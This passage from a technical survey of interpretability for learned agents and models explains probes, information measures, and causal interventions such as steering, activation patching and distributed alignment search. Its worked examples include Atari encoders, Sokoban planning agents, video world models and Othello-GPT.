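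If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however large, because a lower cross-entropy gives a tighter lower bound. Following this approach, Pimentel and colleagues compared two models in eleven languages: BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, and fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than fastText's in only five languages, and in some of the others it was lower. On their assumptions, BERT's vector can't contain less information, because it determines the word and hence the fastText vector. They attributed the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. So even their large probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

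The argument is weaker for agents than for sentence models. Equality requires the latent state to preserve every detail of the history, with unlimited numerical precision. A recurrent network can forget parts of the history, and OpenVLA keeps no history at all. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the latent state contains the information about in(cup, drawer) at all. When the drawer is in plain view, it almost certainly does, and a probe mainly measures how easily the information can be extracted.

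Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be worth measuring, but want a more rigorous definition. One approach is to restrict the probe deliberately. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) fixes a family V of predictors. Usable information is then the reduction in loss that the latent state makes possible for that family:

I_V(Z → Y) = (lowest loss without Z) − (lowest loss with Z).

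The paper gives the example of intercepted messages in code. They contain a great deal of information, in the ordinary sense, about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use none of it. Decrypting them creates usable information without adding any to the original messages. Similarly, a network can turn pixels into a latent state from which a single dot product gives the drawer's position. With suitable restrictions on V, the measure reduces to R². The linear family is a reasonable choice for neural networks because their later layers also begin with dot products.

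Description length, the approach of Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measures the effort a probe needs. Imagine that Alice has the latent states and the labels, Bob has only the latent states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% uncompressed. Both of them then fit the same probe to those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They refit after every block, and the blocks roughly double in size. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

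t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | latent states in block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. If a variable is easy to pick up from a few examples, the code is short.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large MLP. For the first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the code lengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. For the layer below, which represents words without their context, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. The code was still shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits, against 302 for the random ones) because the probe learned them from fewer examples. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

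### Game encoders and exploring agents

The Atari benchmark of Anand and colleagues was an early systematic test on the state variables of interactive environments. It compared image encoders rather than complete agents. Each encoder turned a frame into 256 numbers, and in the main experiment the frames came from random play. After removing duplicate frames, the researchers fitted linear classifiers to 35,000 frames and tested them on 10,000 others. They also dropped variables that hardly changed, defined as those with entropy below 0.6. A variable that is true in 3% of frames has an entropy of about 0.19 bits, so it would have been dropped.

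| Encoder | F1, all variables | F1, positions of small objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Next-frame pixel prediction | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The untrained network reached much of the best unsupervised score. ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues proposed, learns to recognise which image patches come from consecutive frames, and it scored 0.24 higher than the untrained network. The variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct frames, scored lower than the untrained network. It probably has trouble with small objects because a ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error.

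Different training objectives also favoured different variables. In the game Boxing, CPC must distinguish true later frames from false ones, and the on-screen clock is nearly enough to do this. Probes on the CPC encoder scored 0.79 for the clock and 0.19 for the player's horizontal position. With pixel prediction, the scores were 0.27 and 0.54. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng et al., 2023) later used the same memory labels and linear probes on 20 games.

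*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) probed recurrent agents that explored a simulated room with objects of 50 shapes and 10 colours. An agent earned a point for each object it reached for the first time. The probe was a second recurrent network, which started from the agent's latent state, received a question such as "What shape is the red object?" and gave a one-word answer. It did not influence the agent's training. The score counted only answers at the end of an episode, when the object was often out of view, so it largely measured memory.

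One agent learned only from the reward. Two others also learned to predict what they would see next. The contrastive agent learned to tell real future observations from ones taken from other episodes, and SimCore learned to generate future images pixel by pixel. Das and colleagues added a blind baseline that received the questions but no images, and an agent trained directly on the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

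| Agent | All questions | Shape of the red object | Colour of the chair near the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 29 | 4 | 9 |
| Reward only | 31 | 4 | 9 |
| Contrastive prediction | 32 | 6 | 10 |
| SimCore | 60 | 72 | 59 |
| Trained on the questions | 63 | 96 | 72 |

The blind baseline scored 70% on questions that compared the numbers of two kinds of object, so SimCore's 73% there means very little.

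All the sighted agents explored well, and their rewards did not reveal the gap between SimCore and the rest. The reward-only agent would have gained little by remembering shapes and colours, because every object was worth the same. The contrastive agent shows that prediction alone was not enough either. Its false observations came from other rooms with other objects, so it may have found a shortcut like the clock in Boxing, but Das and colleagues did not test this.

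Deeper probes, up to 12 layers, extracted more from SimCore, but no probe recovered the answers from the reward-only agent. This suggests, but does not prove, that the information was missing rather than just hard to extract. SimCore's probe also did well above chance on combinations of shape and colour left out of its training questions, so it had not simply memorised pairs. The ranking of the three agents was similar in a second simulated environment.

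### Motion in video models

Recent video models are far larger than these agents. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict its own representations of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE-v2 learns to fill in missing pixels. The probed networks are encoders that don't choose actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

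Joseph and colleagues simulated a rolling ball to get exact labels. One set of 392 videos covered 8 directions, 7 speeds and 7 starting positions, and another set of 280 covered accelerations. The smallest V-JEPA 2 model yields 1,024 numbers per video after averaging over image patches. With more numbers than videos, a linear probe can fit almost any labels in its training set, so only its scores on unseen videos are informative. They used five-fold grouped cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set and related videos stay in the same fifth. Their probes predicted the sine and cosine of the angle because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction.

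Probes could decode speed and the size of the acceleration from the early layers, but could decode direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes that separated physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as clips in which an object vanishes, rose from near 50% accuracy to between 85% and 95% in V-JEPA 2. Their accuracy fell again towards the output, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated the model.

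A direction probe fitted to one part of the frame carried over to other parts only in layers past the one-third point, which suggests that the later layers represent direction independently of the ball's position. R² for direction reached 0.97 in the ball videos. In more complicated scenes with several objects, R² rose at a similar depth but stayed below about 0.4 for the velocities of individual objects.

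A linear probe can decode a variable well even when the variable is spread across many lines in the latent space. Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe for a ball's direction of motion, removed the line it used from the activations, and fitted another to what was left. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the probes did no better than chance. When they shifted the activations along a single probe's line to change the ball's apparent direction, the decoded direction was still more than 80° from the target. Shifting along all the lines together brought the error below half a degree. They measured these errors with the probes, so the result does not show that the model relies on direction for its own predictions. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on the study by intervening on VideoMAE's representations while the model runs.

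## Intervening on state variables to test whether they are used

A probe can read a variable that the rest of the agent ignores. For example, an image encoder that preserves most of the camera image will preserve the drawer's position, whether or not the task requires it. A variable may also be readable only because it is correlated with another one that the agent does use.

Experimenters test whether an agent uses a state variable by intervening on the agent's latent state during a run. They usually erase a direction from the latent state, add one, or swap in activations from another run.

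### Erasing, adding and swapping

Let w be the direction that a linear probe has found for a variable. To erase it, the experimenter subtracts the part of the latent state that lies along w:

z′ = z − ((w · z)/(w · w)) w.

In the invented kitchen example, the direction for open(drawer) is w = (1, 1). Erasing it turns (0, 2) into (−1, 1), whose components sum to 0. If the arm still moves exactly as before, the robot was probably not relying on that direction at that step.

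A change in behaviour is harder to interpret. With the cut-off at 1, a sum of 0 means that the drawer is shut, not that information about it is missing, so a robot that went back to the handle would be acting on a false value. Replacing the sum with its average over the five steps, 1.6, would make the drawer count as open throughout. Erasing the sum also destroys holding(cup), which depends on it, so the experimenter could not tell which variable mattered. A lack of change can also mislead if the network stores many copies of the variable, as Joseph and colleagues found for a ball's direction of motion in video models.

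Adding a direction, or steering, means setting z′ = z + αw, where the experimenter chooses α. With α = −1, (0, 2) becomes (−1, 1) and the drawer counts as shut. The same addition at step 2, when the robot is holding the cup, turns (2, 2) into (1, 1). The sum falls from 4 to 2, so the drawer still counts as open but the cup no longer counts as held. The right α therefore depends on the state. A very large α produces vectors that never occur in normal use, so odd behaviour may show only that the network fails on such vectors.

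Swapping, also called an interchange intervention or activation patching, takes its values from a real run. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then copies part of the latent state from the source run into the base run. For example, the base could be step 3, when the cup is in the open drawer and the latent state is (2, 0), and the source could be step 0, when the latent state is (−1, 1). Copying only the sum and leaving the difference at 2 gives (1, −1), the latent state of step 4, when the cup is in a shut drawer. A robot that uses the variable should now stop, as if the task were finished. Copying the whole vector would also have made the latent state represent the cup as outside the drawer.

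### A swap on a Boolean task

Swaps are most informative when a symbolic algorithm gives a definite prediction for each one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network for logical AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes two hidden numbers,

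h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The network's output is always correct. A natural hypothesis is that it runs a simple algorithm that stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, and combines them. The hypothesis must also specify where each variable is stored, for example V₁ in h₁ and V₂ in h₂.

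To test V₁, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ changes to true and V₂ stays true, so the output should become true. In the network, h₁ changes to 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs false and the swap fails.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Four bases and four sources make 16 pairs, and the other 15 match, so IIA for V₁ is 94%. An intervention that did nothing would still score 75%, because in 12 of the 16 pairs the swap should leave the output unchanged. In the four pairs where the output should change, the network's output matches the algorithm's in three. An IIA score should therefore be compared with a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy should.

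### Steering a Sokoban agent

Some of the most detailed interventions on a trained agent come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) networks, a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They learn only from rewards, and their design includes no explicit world model. The latent state is laid out like the board, with a vector of 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. The network updates all of these vectors three times before each move.

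Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two variables at every square. The first is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will push a box off the square. Each variable is up, down, left or right, or never if the event won't happen later in the episode.

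Unlike open(drawer), these variables describe the future. The agent can see the whole board, so a match to a box's current position would show little. Where the box will go next depends on what the agent will do, and the researchers could label it only after the episode ended. Their evidence is therefore about the agent's plan, including the plan's expected effects on the boxes, and only indirectly about the present state of the world.

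Linear probes that read just the 32 numbers at a square predicted both variables far better than probes on the raw board did. Each value k has its own probe direction wₖ, and the intervention added that direction to the latent state at a chosen square:

z′ = z + wₖ.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the direction for movement along the long route to the square or squares at its start. They repeated the first addition at every step, and the second until the agent had made the corresponding move. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with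 random vectors of similar length.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. Their results varied, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so some random vectors must have worked well and others hardly at all. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. This makes the result for boxes in layer 1 fairly weak. In layer 3, the gap of more than 70 points for both kinds of route is hard to explain unless the agent uses the variables.

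In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan that the probes decoded also changed after the intervention. They also saved the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could read the two variables well. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the steering results.

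### Plans in single channels

Bush and colleagues had to fit probes to find their directions, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found this unnecessary in another DRC network. They inspected by hand all 96 channels in its three layers, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers taken across all squares of the board. In some channels, a high value at a square meant that a box there would later be pushed in one particular direction. They classified 59 as "path channels", which together hold the planned movements of the boxes and the agent. The other 37 included channels for the immediate next action and for the locations of objects, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

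To test this classification, they set a channel's stored value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation, so the channel kept its short-term information but lost anything carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The first drop might have been larger only because more channels were changed, so they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

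Next, they edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. The table gives the share of successes over 10,000 moves. The last two rows use probe directions instead of channels.

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
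| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The first two rows are unsurprising, since those channels pass the chosen action to the output. The comparison between channels and probes matters more. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because the probes give weight both to path channels and to channels that merely correlate with them. This fits the results for the agent's movement, but for boxes the difference is only about four points, and each figure has a margin of error of two points or more.

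The 20.7% success rate for steering the agent's movement also does not necessarily conflict with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved, because the tests were different. Agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent is walking rather than pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not filter out the pushes. In the levels Bush and colleagues used, all the boxes were in another part of the board, so the agent was walking when it chose its route. They also edited several squares and kept doing so for many steps.

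Because the channels had clear meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could also intervene on the weights between them. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Others make competing directions at the same square suppress each other. When they removed the suppressing weights between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

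### Learning where to swap

In Sokoban the variables happened to lie in single channels. The AND network failed one of its swaps because each of its hidden numbers mixes the two inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that turning the axes by 20° separates them again:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂.

In the swap that failed, the base now has y = (0, 1) and the source has y = (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source gives (1, 1). Rotating back to the original axes gives h = (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true". All 16 swaps now succeed, so the algorithm was right and the earlier failure came from assuming the wrong locations.

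In a real network nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both latent states by the same rotation matrix R.
3. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R and run the remaining layers.
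5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Researchers then compute IIA on pairs that they kept out of the fitting.

The theory behind the method is causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Let τ translate the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention I,

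τ(L with I, run on x) = H with τ(I), run on τ(x).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. A network with an IIA of 100% on every possible swap would satisfy this condition for the values that real inputs produce. Lower scores measure how close the network comes to doing so.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task with four items, w, x, y and z, in which the network predicts whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". DAS found locations for both equalities with 100% IIA. It also reached 100% on a language task in which two sentences differ in a single word and the model predicts whether the first implies the second. The algorithm's variable was whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But further analysis showed that the coordinates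 DAS had found could be split into one part for each word, so they encoded the two words rather than the relation between them. The coordinates for the equality task could not be split this way.

The same could happen with a robot. A group of coordinates that held the positions of the cup and the drawer might pass every swap for in(cup, drawer), with later layers computing the relation. A perfect IIA would then correctly show what the robot's behaviour depends on, but not that the network had already computed the atom itself.

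### Any network can match any algorithm

DAS has more freedom than the Sokoban interventions. A probe learns to predict a label, and its direction may or may not have the expected effect on behaviour. DAS adjusts the map until the behaviour matches the algorithm's. A rotation limits how much the map can be adjusted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map φ, which they call an alignment map, can be any invertible function on a layer's activations. The swap still consists of applying φ, copying some coordinates, applying the inverse φ⁻¹ and running the remaining layers.

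They proved that with no other limit on φ, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, for all swaps between real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
- The network is input-injective: at every layer, different inputs produce different latent states.
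- The network is output-surjective: at every layer, each output has at least one latent state that would clearly produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights are input-injective with probability one if activations have unlimited precision, but a recurrent agent that forgets part of its history is not input-injective. An agent with only a few possible actions should easily satisfy output-surjectivity.

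The AND network is small enough to show how the proof works. An odd but correct algorithm for AND first computes a variable S, which is true if the two inputs are the same, and then answers "true" if S and x₁ are both true. But nothing in the network's weights resembles a check for sameness.

If we number the four latent states in the earlier table from 1 to 4, and φ sends latent state n to the point (n, n), then either coordinate alone is enough to identify the input. The first coordinate can therefore stand for S, with 1 and 4 meaning "same" and 2 and 3 meaning "different".

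Swapping the first coordinate, with (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, gives the point (1, 3), because the base is at (3, 3) and the source is at (1, 1). No real input produces that point, and φ⁻¹ is not yet defined there. According to the algorithm, S is now true and x₁ is still true, so the output should be "true". φ⁻¹(1, 3) can therefore be set to any unused latent state for which the network outputs "true", such as h = (2, 2). Doing the same for the other 11 mixed points, with a different latent state for each, brings IIA to 100%.

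The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Input-injectivity and countable inputs ensure that there are enough real numbers to give every latent state a unique label in every coordinate. The spare neuron carries the values of earlier variables forward. Output-surjectivity ensures that some latent state has the required output after each swap. The network itself contributes very little, because φ⁻¹ is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

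### Experiments with flexible maps

A proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear one like the rotation in DAS, and nonlinear ones made from invertible neural networks of various sizes.

On the equality task, a nonlinear map gave close to perfect IIA in all three layers, while the linear map gave high IIA in the early layers and much lower IIA in the third. The linear results alone could suggest that the two equalities are present early on and then disappear. On untrained networks with random weights, the largest map still reached more than 80% on new test inputs, where guessing would give about 50%.

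The language task used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable is whether the giver was named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

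The size of the map mattered less as training went on. The largest Pythia model in the study began to master the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and the linear map came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own performance. This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to extract, although this change can't be seen in the largest map's score.

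Perhaps the most useful experiment is one in which the correct answer was known. Sutter and colleagues wrote the same logical function in two ways,

(a and b) or (b and c)
b and (a or c),

where a, b and c are themselves equalities between pairs of vectors. They trained networks to store the intermediate values of one version in their second layer. With linear maps, IIA was close to perfect for the version that the network had learned, and about 75% or 65% for the other, depending on which version that was. With nonlinear maps the difference almost vanished.

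### Restricting the map

One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction, because a linear map can't send each mixed point to an arbitrary location. In the AND example, the latent state for (1, 0) has length 1 and the one for (0, 0) is the origin. Whatever the rotation, swapping a coordinate between them can't lengthen the first vector. Two numbers that form a vector of length 1 or less add up to at most √2, or about 1.41, which is below the 1.8 needed for "true", so the odd algorithm always fails this swap.

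Similarly, the theorem does not undermine the Sokoban results, because neither intervention method is flexible enough to encode a lookup table. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single channels. Bush and colleagues used linear probes trained to predict the variables rather than to make the agent take the long route.

This reply assumes that networks store variables linearly. A linear map will miss a variable that the agent uses but stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences this way. They also found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

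Linear swaps can also mislead by changing behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive, a point Sutter and colleagues attribute to Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a latent state is (1, 0) when the drawer is open and (−1, 0) when it is shut. Later layers ignore the first number, but would send the arm to the handle if the second were negative, which never happens in normal use. Replacing the component of an "open" run along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of a "shut" run gives (0, −1). The arm then goes to the handle, which wrongly suggests that the robot relies on the first number. Wu and colleagues reply that such cases may be artefacts of particular evaluation methods, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

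A second response is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. The Pythia results support this, since smaller maps became sufficient as the model learned. However, as Sutter and colleagues point out, research on probes never settled how much accuracy should justify how much complexity. Comparison with a random network helps somewhat, because if the same map does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score is not evidence of what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues note that others have already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction for a related purpose. These checks can expose a map that is too powerful, but they don't give a principled limit on complexity.

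Researchers can also require the map to work on unseen inputs, since the theorem guarantees a map only for a known set of inputs. For example, one of the equality-task algorithms stores the first of the four items. When Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps for this algorithm to 1.28 million examples, IIA stayed near 50%. When they used only 1,000 examples, IIA on those same examples rose above 99%, presumably because the map could memorise them.

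The results depend heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences, and models with random weights still scored 100%. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for fitting and testing, the maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. However, random networks in the equality task scored above 80% on entirely new vectors, so new inputs do not always reveal when the map, rather than the network, is doing the computation.

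This is probably the best of the three replies for work on agents, provided the test differs from the fitting data in more than the individual frames. For the kitchen robot, researchers could fit the map on some drawers and cups and test the swaps on others. They could also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the robot's network.

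## Choosing the symbols: evidence from board games

When a probe can't read a variable, or a swap has no effect, the agent may lack the information, or the experimenter may have described the world with variables that the agent doesn't use. The best-studied example of the second case is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It stores the board in a simple form, but the form seemed complicated at first because researchers were looking for a slightly different description of the board.

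In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so you can't tell who owns each square directly from the list of moves.

### Reading the board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its input was a sequence of square names such as "C5", with no depiction of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that started with a particular one of the four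 possible opening moves and trained again, the error rate on new games was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, while nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones. They concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

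To test whether the network used this representation, they picked a disc and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified it as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06 against 2.59. So the network's moves depended on this representation of the board, even for positions absent from its training data.

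### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, made the same comparison on a network they trained themselves. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

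| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% | – |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Following a single disc through a game shows why the labels matter. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 when the disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours".

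| Position | t | m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black is about to move | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black has played elsewhere | −1 | −1 | black |
| White has captured the disc | +1 | −1 | white |

If black's next move leaves the disc unchanged, the disc will be white with white to move, so t = −1 and m = +1. Suppose the latent state contains only these two numbers. A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" from m alone, but it cannot read the colour, which is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. The two black points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have their midpoint at (0, 0), and so do the two white points. A linear rule that put both black points above its cut-off and both white points below it would therefore have to put (0, 0) both above and below. A nonlinear probe can separate the colours by computing the absolute value of m + t, which is 2 for black and 0 for white.

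This also explains the size of the original error. Discs fill about 47% of the squares on average, and a linear function of the moves is enough to find the empty squares. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong on about 23% of squares, close to the error rate all three teams measured.

Changes in a relative label don't always match changes in the square. In the table, m changes when black plays elsewhere, although the disc is unaffected, and stays the same when white captures the disc. A variable that changes only when the square does must combine m with the turn.

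Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board by adding a probe direction to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit, and removing a disc left 0.02 against 2.73. These results confirm that the directions matter, but they don't show that "mine" is a better variable than "black". At any given move, turning one of the opponent's discs into one's own is the same change as turning white into black, or black into white, depending on whose turn it is, which is why both editing methods worked. There is better evidence for relative labels: a simpler map suffices, and some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier moves, attend to only one player's moves. Relative labels also suit the task because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

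With only the linear probe and the original labels, Li and colleagues might have concluded that the network did not properly represent the board. Nanda and colleagues draw a more general lesson about projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. That neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Restricting the matching function to linear maps therefore favours some descriptions of the world over others.

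Even with the right labels, a probe can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of a deeper one, where it was right on about 91% of squares. Yet editing the one-layer network's representation of the board did not change its moves as it should have. In the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were near their most accurate there.

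### Similar networks, unknown variables

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

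Yuan and Søgaard wanted to avoid the weaknesses of probes, so they compared the models with one another. They learned a linear map from one model's final activations to another's and measured how similar the mapped activations were to the real ones. Cosine similarity, which is 100% for vectors that point the same way, ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs they report. In the examples they show, the square whose vector was most similar to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing studies.

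Similarity between networks is weaker evidence for a match with the board state. Two networks could have similar activations because both keep a list of past moves, or because both represent which squares are neighbours. The comparison also used versions of the models trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, those versions made illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so networks can have highly similar activations without representing the board accurately. The experiment suggests that different architectures learn related representations, but it can't show which symbols those representations match.

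### Many local rules

In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that the network updates its board by combining many rules, each about a small part of the board. A person might instead use one general procedure, looking along each line from the new disc and turning over whatever it traps. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one of the network's rules shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is sometimes wrong, because the rule applies regardless of whose discs were on B4 and C4, and later layers then have to correct the error.

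They also counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a particular move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of these, or groups of them, with an F1 above 0.99. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Trees at most four levels deep described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7).

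Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one arrangement. For squares outside the centre, this cut the probability of the corresponding move to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different arrangement made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways to recognise legal moves.

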